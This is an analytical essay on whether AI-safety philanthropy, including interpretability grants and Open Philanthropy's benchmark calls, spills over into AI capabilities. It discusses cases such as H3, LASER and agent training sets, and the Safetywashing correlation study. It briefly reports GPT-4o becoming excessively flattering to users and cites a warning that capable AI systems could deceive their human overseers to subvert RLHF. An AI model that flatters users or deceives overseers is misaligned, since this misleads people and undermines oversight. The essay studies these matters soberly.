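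His history is also less reassuring about the community's influence outside research. Linch gave the example of DeepMind, whose founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were concerned about safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, introduced them to Peter Thiel, their first funder. A community worried about AI therefore helped start a company that builds frontier models, though not through technical safety research. Chan's multiplier compares kinds of research, so it does not cover introductions or career choices.

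### A precedent in human feedback

Chan made one exception to his historical claim, for a few people who began applied research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and researchers train a second model to predict which one people will prefer. They then train the original model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Chan thought this research had made language models commercially viable and that the people responsible "did not do a good thing".

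Linch had already discussed this with a commenter who thought that almost none of the community's harmful capability advances had come from people aiming at safety. Linch mostly agreed, but he considered RLHF the strongest candidate for a technical safety project with an unclear overall effect. He was also a little worried about Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. He added that safety work could make AI capabilities seem more exciting or less evil, whatever its technical results.

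It is hard to judge how much harm RLHF did. Chan was unsure exactly what had happened and how much difference the safety community had made. If companies would have developed the method themselves a few months later, the community's contribution to capabilities was modest.

RLHF is an imperfect precedent for interpretability because it changes how a model behaves, whereas many interpretability projects only describe the model's internals, and a developer would still have to turn that description into a method. But some of the research that Schmidt Sciences cites is closer to RLHF. When developers reward a model for satisfying a deception monitor, the monitor serves much the same function as the model that predicts human preferences in RLHF. Developers could replace the monitor with a probe for correct medical answers and train for accuracy in the same way.

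A method can also become less useful for safety while staying commercially valuable. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy warned that sufficiently capable AI systems could subvert RLHF by exploiting flaws in the rewards or deceiving their human overseers. RLHF would still have helped companies build the products that paid for those systems. The same could happen to an interpretability method that works on today's models but fails on later ones.

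### Ties to AI companies

The reader who refused to donate was right that the appeal included people with ties to Anthropic. Chan said that Shauna Kravec and Nova DasSarma worked there. They had received an earlier grant and were not fund managers. Their $50,000 came from a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, and paid for computing infrastructure and support for AI safety researchers.

Chan suspected that he had the most direct ties to Anthropic and OpenAI of any of the managers, through his work at ARC Evals. Before joining ARC Evals, he had worried about spillover and about "safety-washing", safety work that mainly makes a company look responsible. He had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic the previous December.

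Someone with Chan's experience may be better than an outsider at recognising which findings a product team would want, but may also find it awkward to describe a partner's research as dangerous. The fund accepted this trade-off by design. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the fund relied largely on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted grantees to do.

In 2020, one manager imagined that with $1 billion to give away, they would be tempted to become a leading early investor in AI start-ups, to influence the companies' direction rather than to make money.

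Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, said in the Long-Term Future Fund session that the fund allowed some grants with potential personal conflicts of interest and used safeguards to protect the decision. He recalled one earlier case that the fund might not have handled well. A manager with a link to one applicant can stay out of the vote, as Evan Hubinger did in 2021, but this helps less if many of the people qualified to judge interpretability proposals have ties to the same few companies.

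Habryka was more concerned about money and power. He believed that people's views of AI risk were substantially distorted because some of them were making billions of dollars from capability advances and worried about who would control AI. Either distortion can arise without a tie between a manager and an applicant, so a rule on personal conflicts would not cover it.

Employees of AI companies can also be donors. In 2023 Linch said the fund was willing to accept their money but, as far as he knew, had not received much. By 2026, according to *Closing the LTFF*, other funders were considering how to spend billions of philanthropic dollars from such employees. Donors who own shares in a company have a financial interest in safety research that also improves its products. They may give against that interest, but the conflict is larger than the one the reader complained about in 2023.

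Some of the fund's grantees later joined companies such as Anthropic and DeepMind. Linch thought safety work there was a good or even great idea, though he did not consider the case for it very robust. He was fairly opposed to taking other jobs there because their contribution to capabilities seemed high.

Chan argued that a shortage of grants was probably sending more researchers to Anthropic. He knew of people interviewing for its capabilities teams because they wanted a reasonably secure job close to safety and nothing else was available. Another manager replied that this was true while money was scarce, but that with more money the fund would also support promising people who were still learning. The manager expected those grants to be more likely to cause spillover.

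The fund's independence from Open Philanthropy also affects spillover. Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the fund's money in 2022 and employed the fund's chair, Bergal. In 2023 Bergal was stepping down as chair, and matched donations replaced Open Philanthropy's fixed grants. *EA Funds organisational update* presents the matching partly as a way for Open Philanthropy to guard against its own blind spots. A more independent fund is more likely to notice a spillover risk that Open Philanthropy has missed, but also to fund a project that Open Philanthropy has refused.

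### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

More recent explanations give little sign that funders have changed their minds about spillover. Open Philanthropy's 2025 statement of its motivations and Schmidt Sciences' 2026 case for interpretability describe the benefits of the research but don't address the objection a reader raised in 2023. Both are invitations to researchers, so the funders had little reason to debate their critics in them.

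The Long-Term Future Fund's circumstances changed much more. In 2023 Chan called it basically the only funder of independent alignment research, and *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* describes it as one of the biggest funders of technical AI safety, particularly for early-stage researchers outside academia. By the time the fund closed, other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical research and career changes. Researchers whom one funder turns down now have more alternatives to a job at an AI company, so refusing a grant because of spillover is less likely to push someone into capabilities work.

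*Closing the LTFF* does not list spillover among the reasons for closing the fund. The outgoing manager thought the AI safety community needed to get better at noticing underrated considerations, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop the necessary depth of thought. The manager also attributed the fund's record mostly to particular people's judgement, which is why its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new name and must earn its own reputation. The fund's informal screen for spillover depended on the same people. The new team, led by Lowe Lundin, may be more or less concerned about spillover than they were.

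Some of the old managers still make grants through Lightcone Commons, where donors have more control over whose judgement they follow. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Donors who want to support the same project share its cost. A donor with the 2023 reader's worries could give all the weight to evaluators who take spillover seriously.

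## How the same funders treat capability-oriented work

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy opened two calls for research on what large language models could do in the real world. Staff discussed this work's likely capability spillover much more openly than they have for interpretability. One call was for benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, with a focus on agents. An agent combines a language model with a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as typing a command or opening a web page, and reports the results back to the model. The other call was for studies and forecasts of how language models would affect the world.

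Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023) that some experts expected AI systems to outperform professionals at almost every task within decades, while others thought people were overstating what the models could do. Open Philanthropy wanted evidence that would reduce this disagreement.

### Cotra's survey

Before the launch, Cotra emailed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on reducing AI risk for several years. She told them she expected the benchmark work to bring superhuman AI sooner. Her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (2023), published on the day the calls opened, describes two ways this could happen. A benchmark might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or it might help researchers improve architectures and training methods more efficiently.

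She thought the benefits outweighed this harm. Good measurements could convince people that very powerful AI was close, if it was, and they could support rules under which developers take stronger precautions as their models become more capable. But she worried about the unilateralist's curse, so she wanted to know whether most informed people would rather stop her.

Her main question was whether running the call would be positive or negative, leaving aside better uses of the resources. Thirty people replied:

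| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were more divided. Sixteen liked the idea, but 11 felt torn or found it complicated.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. Cotra's choice of the 47 matters more. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI risk. Her husband, Paul Christiano, was among the respondents, and because of the marriage she barred his organisation's evaluation team from applying to the call. One reader objected that someone independent should have run the survey, because Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field and the answers were not anonymous. Someone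 who hoped for a future grant might have hesitated to call her project harmful.

Counting votes also leaves out how much harm each person expects. Suppose 25 people each expect a project to do one unit of good, and five each expect it to do ten units of harm. The vote is 25 to 5 in favour, but the average forecast is (25 − 50) ÷ 30, a net harm of about 0.8 units.

Some respondents let Cotra publish their reasoning. Nate Soares had no idea whether the call would do more good than harm. He thought evaluations could give people a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed dangerous capabilities. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on capabilities. Jonathan Uesato was confident that the call was a good idea, and even more confident about tests of specifically dangerous capabilities, because they overlapped less with general AI progress.

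Oliver Habryka, the Long-Term Future Fund manager who had recommended the steering grants, thought the answer depended on what the money would pay for. A $5 million run to train a frontier model on many game environments seemed bad to him, but he thought fine-tuning runs under about $1 million were probably good on balance. He also guessed, unprompted, that generic interpretability research did more good than harm, but he was very uncertain and felt slightly surer about Cotra's benchmarks.

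After the survey, Cotra turned her project description into the public text of the calls. She had planned one call and later split it in two. She did not attribute any change to the survey responses.

The published survey results attracted little discussion. Cotra's LessWrong profile lists the survey with 27 points and one comment, while *AI Timelines*, posted the same day, has 300 points and 136 comments. The one comment on the survey asked for Cotra's view of what Soares and Habryka had written, including Habryka's doubt about interpretability, and nobody answered it there.

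### What the benchmark call allowed

Open Philanthropy offered $300,000 to $3 million for benchmark projects lasting six months to two years. Each project had to produce a set of tasks and the results of at least one agent on them. Staff had three priorities:

- The tasks should measure the real-world skill they claimed to measure.
- The hardest tasks should be consequential, typically taking a human expert at least a few hours.
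- Scores should rise fairly smoothly as models improved, for example because agents could earn partial credit.

The call excluded proposals to design better agents and test them on existing benchmarks. Applicants could improve an agent while establishing a baseline, as long as this was not the project's main purpose. According to the slides for a webinar on the calls, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, both calls excluded projects to build more capable agents or tools. At the webinar, Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy said he expected funded projects to spend most of their effort measuring performance rather than trying to increase it.

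In the benchmark call, staff acknowledged a plausible argument that benchmarks could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. They wrote that the risks were real but smaller than the benefits, and linked to Cotra's account of the survey. A webinar slide on capability externalities suggested that not releasing a benchmark could sometimes reduce the risk. The published call did not require applicants to consider this, or to prevent developers from training on their tasks.

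Some of the features staff wanted in a benchmark would also be useful for training. Training on realistic tasks can build realistic skills, and partial credit can reward progress toward a solution. But staff were also open to benchmarks with only 10 or 20 tasks, each of which might take hours, cost thousands of dollars to run and need a human grader. Such a benchmark would be of little use to a developer looking for thousands of cheap, automatically graded exercises.

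Open Philanthropy gave $2 million through the forecasting call, compared with $25 million through the benchmark call. Suggested projects included controlled trials of whether language models make workers more productive, interviews with AI product teams and a collection of thousands of examples of people using the models at work. The call had no warning about acceleration, though this kind of research could reveal commercial uses and attract investment, one of the dangers Cotra had described in her survey.

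### Grants to people who build agents

The scope rule applied to projects, so a researcher who built agents could still get money for a benchmark. In 2024 a critic complained that at least two grants had gone to professors developing agents. One was a $1,045,620 grant to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who described his goal as building intelligent agents. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* dates the award to May 2024.

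The other was a $547,452 grant to Carnegie Mellon University, led by Graham Neubig. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web Based Tasks* describes a test made up of web-based tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. Neubig also co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an open-source software agent. The critic pointed to the webinar as evidence that Open Philanthropy already knew its grants would pay for some agent development. The public records of both grants are a few sentences long and do not mention acceleration.

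The person who replied to the critic in most detail defended funding the useful part of a researcher's work even if other parts were harmful. They accepted that a grant might subsidise the harmful part, but thought it could also draw the researcher's attention away from it. A funder can at least check the result easily, because it is fairly clear whether someone has made a good benchmark. The respondent also thought "advancing capabilities" was too crude a category, because it might include some of the most valuable things people could do as well as some of the worst.

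On acceleration, the author conceded in the same reply that a benchmark gives developers a target, and that this could become a bigger problem as AI approached major effects on the world. But the author thought developers would probably aim at another benchmark without this one, whereas people trying to understand AI progress would lose something new. The author remained mildly sceptical of the grants, mainly because many such projects turn out to be underwhelming.

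The critic also asked whether the sums were reasonable, given that the research group Epoch AI was offering about $100,000 for a six-month contract to lead work on a mathematics benchmark. The reply's author thought the grants looked rather high for the work but normal for academia. Another commenter hoped the grants would attract academics to AI safety. This commenter thought the roughly $1.5 million would probably be poor value if it led to one extra person working on safety a year later, and almost certainly good value if it led to ten.

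### From benchmarks to training data

Someone else in the discussion asked whether the capabilities developed under the grants had become public or were used only for private evaluations. At least some of the later work was public, including both training material and tests.

A coding benchmark contains most of what a developer needs to train a coding agent. Each task has a program with a bug, a description of the bug, and tests that fail until someone fixes it. A developer can run a strong model on the tasks, keep the attempts that pass, and train a weaker model to imitate them. But the developer needs many tasks and should not train on the ones used for the final evaluation, or the score will be misleading.

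Princeton researchers had created SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of this kind, before they received the grant. The grant's most likely product is *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which extends the approach to visual software. Its Stanford and Princeton researchers thanked Open Philanthropy, Oracle and the National Science Foundation for funding but did not name a particular grant. The group's own agent is weaker evidence for the critic. *SWE-agent* (2024) credits Oracle and the National Science Foundation but not Open Philanthropy. The paper first appeared in the month of the Princeton award, so the grant is unlikely to have paid for the agent.

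A later project does connect Open Philanthropy's money with agent development. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) describe a way to make training tasks by inserting faults into working software. Four of them were at Princeton, and they thanked Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for funding. They made about 50,000 tasks from 128 public code repositories for $1,360. They then trained an open model with 32 billion weights on 5,016 successful attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

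The trained model solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for clarity, up 33.4 percentage points from before training. Yang and colleagues released the tasks, the model and the method to "catalyze the development of stronger open-source LM agents". A proposal with that as its main aim would have been ineligible under the benchmark call. But the paper also introduced a benchmark of 300 problems in nine programming languages, and Open Philanthropy may have funded only that part.

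The clearest case is a grant to the University of California, Berkeley, that the critic did not mention. According to Good Ventures' *University of California, Berkeley — Software Engineering Benchmark*, Koushik Sen and his team received $739,866 in August 2024 to develop a benchmark using a framework called Repository2Environment, or R2E. The following April, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), including Sen, credited Open Philanthropy's R2E grant in *R2E-Gym*, a paper on a large set of tasks they had built for training agents.

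Jain and colleagues searched recorded changes to public software for tests that failed on the old version and passed on the new one, and wrote tests automatically where none existed. A language model then used each change and its tests to write a realistic description of the fault. This produced more than 8,100 tasks. The researchers removed tasks that shared a repository with SWE-bench and trained an open model on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successful attempts at the rest. After training, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 34.4%.

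They raised the score further by having the model attempt each problem 26 times and choosing the most promising answer. One method ran automatically written tests, and another used a second model to estimate the probability that an attempt was correct. Each method alone levelled off at around 42% or 43%, but together they reached 51.0%.

Grants for measurement therefore probably helped improve agents, though not necessarily the best ones. Both teams trained their models to imitate stronger Claude models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored 58.2% with the agent software that Yang and colleagues used. The research narrowed the gap between open models and the frontier. It could also have helped frontier companies, which could use the same methods to make new tasks, but neither paper shows that any did.

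An earlier set of training tasks, SWE-Gym, had already raised the same base model's score from 7.0% to 20.6%, so Jain and colleagues' R2E-Gym data accounted for only about half of the total improvement. Yang and colleagues compared their own data with both sets, using 500 training examples from each of the three. Their data did clearly better than SWE-Gym but almost the same as R2E-Gym, so agent developers would have lost little if only one of the two newer projects had gone ahead.

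Newer methods later outperformed this work. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared models trained on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym under the same conditions and found that SWE-smith gave slightly worse results, despite having far more tasks. The paper concluded that real software problems make better training data than artificial ones. Its own agent, trained on a large collection of real problems, beat an earlier open agent that had scored 62.4%.

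Other grants under the call seem to have produced the measurements Open Philanthropy wanted. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), the Carnegie Mellon group's benchmark, acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy, and its subtitle is almost identical to the call's title. The Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley grants totalled $2.3 million, about 9% of the programme. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* records a larger grant of $2,937,000 for testing hacking ability.

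According to Open Philanthropy, by 2025 the British and American government AI safety institutes had used two of the programme's benchmarks, Cybench (hacking challenges) and LAB-Bench (biology research), to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This is close to the benefit Cotra had hoped for, since governments and developers need such measurements before they can base precautions on a model's capabilities.

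### The 2025 call on capability evaluations

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy opened another call for proposals, seeking better evaluations of what AI systems can do. It wanted benchmarks for agents, research on the science of evaluation, and ways for outsiders to test models securely. Unlike the 2023 benchmark call, this one did not discuss whether the funded work might speed up AI. Staff recommended the earlier call as background, though, and may have considered the question settled.

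The 2025 call was more selective about what to measure. A new benchmark had to test a capability directly relevant to a global catastrophe, and staff preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities to tests of general skills. They gave the example of preferring a test of cyberattacks to one of general coding ability. These criteria would have made software engineering benchmarks like those at Princeton and Berkeley harder to justify.

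This preference probably reduces capability spillover, because fewer developers want to sell a model good at cyberattacks than one good at programming. The preference works less well for AI research, the first capability on Open Philanthropy's list. Staff warned in the call that AI systems able to do AI research could dramatically accelerate progress, and noted that developers had strong economic incentives to improve this ability. A good benchmark could show that the danger was close, but it could also give developers a target.

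Open Philanthropy came closest to addressing that problem in a list of possible projects on disclosing evaluation results responsibly, which included how to avoid "turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets". It invited research on the problem but did not require applicants to solve it in their own projects. It recommended that researchers keep some representative tasks out of published benchmarks, mainly so that models could not do well by having seen the answers. Keeping tasks private also stops outsiders from training on them.

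Other parts of the call could have increased spillover. Staff considered it a bonus if tasks had detailed scores and opportunities for feedback, which are also useful for training. They asked how much performance improves with further investment in methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools, and how the returns vary between models. Evaluators need this information to estimate what a model could do for a determined user, but developers could use it to decide where to spend their money.

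### Explaining the difference

Open Philanthropy's published calls for capability measurement and interpretability differ most clearly in how they dealt with acceleration in 2023:

| | Capability benchmarks, 2023 | Capability evaluations, 2025 | Interpretability, 2021 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published survey on whether the programme would do net harm | Yes, of 47 people before launch | No | No |
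| Acceleration weighed in the call | Yes | No | No |
| Scope rule against projects mainly meant to improve performance | Yes | No | No |

Open Philanthropy published little about acceleration when it awarded individual grants in either field. The Princeton grant's record omits that the programme's leader expected such work to bring superhuman AI sooner. The extra scrutiny in 2023 concerned whether to run the programme at all. If staff also assessed the acceleration risk of each proposal, they did not publish those assessments.

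The simplest explanation for that scrutiny is that funders expected more spillover from this work. Cotra said she believed it would speed up AI, whereas in 2025 Open Philanthropy's safety staff thought interpretability methods rarely outperformed simpler ones. It makes sense to check more carefully where the expected harm is greater, but this would not justify skipping the check for every interpretability project, especially as the 2025 safety call welcomed some capability elicitation that could directly improve a model. Not everyone agreed about where the risk was greater, and Habryka was slightly more confident in the benchmark call than in generic interpretability research.

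Public criticism is a weaker explanation. Cotra sent her survey before the calls were public, and the complaint about grants to agent builders came the following year. She may have expected objections, since she used the survey to find out whether informed people would want to stop her. But Open Philanthropy's next capability call dealt with acceleration less fully, the opposite of what we would expect if criticism had made the funder more careful.

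Staff may also have treated interpretability as safety work by definition. Someone who proposes to measure how well AI can replace software engineers has to explain why a funder worried about AI should pay for it, which naturally raises the question of harm. An interpretability proposal is already labelled as safety work, so that question may never come up. The published record is consistent with this explanation, but also with staff having privately judged the spillover from interpretability too small to mention.

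The 2025 evaluation call covered much the same subject as the 2023 benchmark call but had no published survey or discussion of acceleration. Catherine Brewer wrote most of it, with help from Alex Lawsen, and Cotra was one of several colleagues who advised. Cotra's check may therefore have been her own initiative rather than standard procedure for capability work. If so, the lack of a similar check for interpretability is weaker evidence of how Open Philanthropy viewed the field, because no rule would have required one.

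In 2017, Open Philanthropy accepted a much more direct connection with capability work when it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, joined OpenAI's board. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, including a chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the research the grant would fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, rejected the application that its managers could not distinguish from ordinary capabilities research.

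Cotra's method would work just as well for interpretability. She used five substantive questions, a one-page summary of the risks and benefits, and a four-page description of the projects she expected to fund. Open Philanthropy could have sent similar documents about its seven areas of transparency research to many of the same people and asked which areas they would leave out.

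## Tests for capability spillover and the studies behind them

People answering a survey like Cotra's need evidence for their answers. Researchers have traced a new model design back to interpretability research, measured how an edit to a model's weights changes its scores, and checked whether safety benchmarks mostly track capability. Others have proposed questions to ask before a project begins or before its results come out. A funder could build a screen from any of these, although none of the studies follows a philanthropic grant from award to spillover.

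### From induction heads to the H3 architecture

The best-documented case begins with a 2022 Anthropic paper on induction heads. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a story, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". The researchers argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

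In December 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, drew on that research to design a new kind of layer, called H3. They were looking for an alternative to attention, the mechanism in standard language models (Transformers) that compares each token with the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work attention has to do. A state space model avoids this by reading the text in order and carrying forward a running summary:

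xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at position i, xᵢ is the summary, yᵢ is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The computation grows only a little faster than the length of the text, but existing state space models were worse than Transformers at predicting language.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small artificial tasks based on research into induction heads. In one, a model reads a string of symbols containing a special marker. When the marker reappears, the model must recall the symbol that followed it the first time. In the other, called associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must then supply the number paired with a given letter. Small attention models scored 100% on both tasks. A recent state space design, Gated State Spaces, scored 78% on associative recall and only 6.8% on the marker task, where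 guessing would score 5%.

Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens across a text. They built H3 to do both. One component holds the most recent tokens, another can store information for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs by other signals lets the layer make comparisons. H3 scored 100% on the marker task and 99.8% on associative recall.

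The interpretability research therefore gave Fu and colleagues a reason to think these two abilities mattered and a way to test for them with little compute. Most of the parts came from other work. For example, the multiplication came from linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less compute, and the long-term memory came from earlier state space models.

Fu and colleagues then trained several model designs, each with about 125 million weights, on the same ordinary text. The table shows each model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better.

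| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

On its own, H3 was 3 points better than the older state space design and nearly matched the Transformer. With two attention layers added to each, H3 beat the Transformer by 1 point and the older design beat it by 0.8 points. Most of the H3 hybrid's lead therefore did not depend on H3, at least at this size.

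The hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer, because a state space model can work from its running summary without rereading the whole text. Fu and colleagues also wrote a faster training algorithm that works for any state space model. Neither the faster generation nor the training algorithm required knowledge of induction heads.

The team might have found the weakness and developed H3 without Anthropic's paper. Associative recall dates from 2016, and existing state space models already did worse on it than attention. The research on induction heads made the task look relevant to real language and added a second task on which these models failed much more obviously. It probably led to H3 sooner.

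Screening by philanthropic funders would not have stopped either piece of research in this case. Anthropic did the work on induction heads. Fu and colleagues thanked American government agencies, including NSF and military research offices, and a long list of companies, but no AI safety philanthropies.

### How much the H3 case proves

Magdalena Wache drew attention to the case in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post for AI safety researchers. She also cited Hyena, a later architecture whose designers wrote that their work would not have been possible without research into how Transformers work internally. Wache doubted that either paper would bring powerful AI much closer, because she did not expect this type of architecture to become the state of the art. But the case persuaded her that understanding models better can advance capabilities as well as safety. She thought this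 was a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but remained undecided because secrecy would slow the field.

Lawrence Chan, the Long-Term Future Fund manager who made the ten-to-one argument, replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Other researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, and as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to overtake designs based on human insight. But he acknowledged that because so few advances last, each case provides very little evidence, and a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

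The Stanford researcher Christopher Potts sees a much better record. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists cases in which interpretability improved models, including:

- a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers, which its inventors used to find a better one
- H3 and a later state space model called BASED
- the discovery of register tokens, extra inputs that improved image models

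Potts also says that close study of what models learn led to better positional encodings, which tell a model where each token comes in the text. The improved encodings helped make today's very long inputs possible. Someone in the discussion of Wache's post also cited positional encodings, as an exception to the Bitter Lesson.

Chan and Potts disagree partly because Potts defines interpretability broadly. He includes informal analysis of how networks learn and behave, which has contributed to several lasting improvements. Detailed reverse engineering has contributed to far fewer. Chan's history is therefore less reassuring for a funder whose grants cover the broader kind of research.

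Potts is less positive about safety and knows of no success story there yet. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. Potts wants the field to achieve more concrete improvements to models and to diversify away from AI safety. If applicants follow this advice, funders will see more interpretability proposals that mainly aim to improve capabilities.

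### Raising accuracy by removing parts of the weights

Experiments on a model's performance can measure a capability gain directly. Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide gave removing noise from a model's weights as an example of capability augmentation, citing *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023). The paper's method, LASER, simplifies a few of a model's weights after training.

The weights in one part of a layer form a matrix W, a grid of numbers. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix as a sum:

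W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a simple pattern, and the numbers σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, … give the patterns' strengths, from strongest to weakest. Keeping only the first r terms gives the best approximation to W with r patterns. Sharma and colleagues chose a matrix, deleted its weaker patterns and measured the model's accuracy. They repeated this for many matrices and degrees of deletion, used a fifth of the questions in each test to choose the best edit, and reported the results on the rest.

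The table gives some of their results for GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion.

| Test | GPT-J before | GPT-J after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (recalling facts) | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| HotPotQA (harder open questions) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 50.2% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
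| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 54.9% | 55.6% | 50.5% | 56.2% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1% | 38.3% | 44.8% | 63.4% |

Some of these gains are large for an edit that needs no retraining. But Sharma and colleagues chose a separate edit for each test and model, so no single edited model achieved all the gains. After one type of edit, GPT-J also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text (its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0). Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the experiment doesn't show how much a frontier model would gain.

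The researchers also investigated why the edits worked. On CounterFact, the edits helped most with facts that seldom appear in GPT-J's training data. When they kept only the weak patterns, the model tended to answer with common words such as "the", or with a wrong answer of the right type. They hypothesize that the weak patterns hold conflicting answers, and that removing them lets the model give the correct one.

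LASER finds its edits by trying them, so a developer could get the higher scores without understanding any of this. With H3, the explanation came first and suggested what to build. A funder that restricted the publication of explanations could therefore have slowed the development of H3 but done almost nothing to stop LASER.

Sharma did the research for LASER as an intern at Microsoft Research to improve performance, and the paper's acknowledgements do not mention a philanthropic funder. LASER is therefore not an example of spillover from a safety grant, and is useful to a funder mainly as a guide to what a grant for removing noise might produce.

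It is also a good template for a test. A funder could ask grantees to run a set of standard capability tests before and after they modify a model, and to report every result. One test would not be enough, since LASER barely improved either model's HotPotQA score but greatly improved Llama 2's reasoning score. Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide suggested something similar for new evaluations of whether models competently break their developers' rules. The guide said these would ideally also measure how much general capability a model loses when researchers make it safer. Tests that measure such a loss would also detect a gain.

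### Correlating safety scores with capability

A funder might also want to know whether an applicant's measure of safety is measuring something else. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress, and it names grant applications as one source, since researchers have a reason to describe their work in terms that appeal to grantmakers.

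The method has three steps:

1. Test many models on many ordinary capability benchmarks, and put the results on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most, and use it to give each model a single capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The result is a correlation between −100% and 100%. A high positive figure means that more capable models also do better on the safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks and 26 chat models, and a single capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to distinguish from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below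 40% as low.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. TruthfulQA, which researchers often use to study truthfulness and deception, had a correlation of 81.2%. A benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, had a correlation of −66.8%, meaning that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks had correlations between −28% and −43%.

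Two measures of the same property can give very different results. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy. In a simple case, if a model always states confidence c and is right with probability p, its score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

where lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but claims 80% is less well calibrated, yet it scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across language models. A measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 20.1%. A funder supporting research on misleading confidence would do much better to ask for the second measure.

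Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it lacked well-established benchmarks. A funder could extend their method by running the same type of lie detector on many models and checking whether it works better on the more capable ones. This would show whether capability raises a safety score, but not whether the detector could make a model more capable, which is the concern with spillover. For example, a detector that works equally well on weak and strong models could still help a developer choose the best of twenty drafts from a model.

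The method is more useful for spotting capability work presented as safety work. Suppose an applicant proposed LASER as a way to make models more truthful, and cited Llama 2's rise from 50.5% to 56.2% on TruthfulQA. A reviewer who knew that TruthfulQA scores correlate closely with capability would ask for a different measure, such as whether the edited model was less likely to say things it internally represented as false.

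### Questions to ask before funding or publication

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a more direct test in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), two years before the correlation study, which they also worked on. The paper recommends that safety researchers measure how much a method improves a safety goal and whether people can use it to increase general capabilities. It also includes an "X-risk sheet", a form on which researchers explain how a project bears on existential risk. The rule for the computing cluster at CAIS, where Hendrycks works, gives almost the same examples of general capabilities as the paper.

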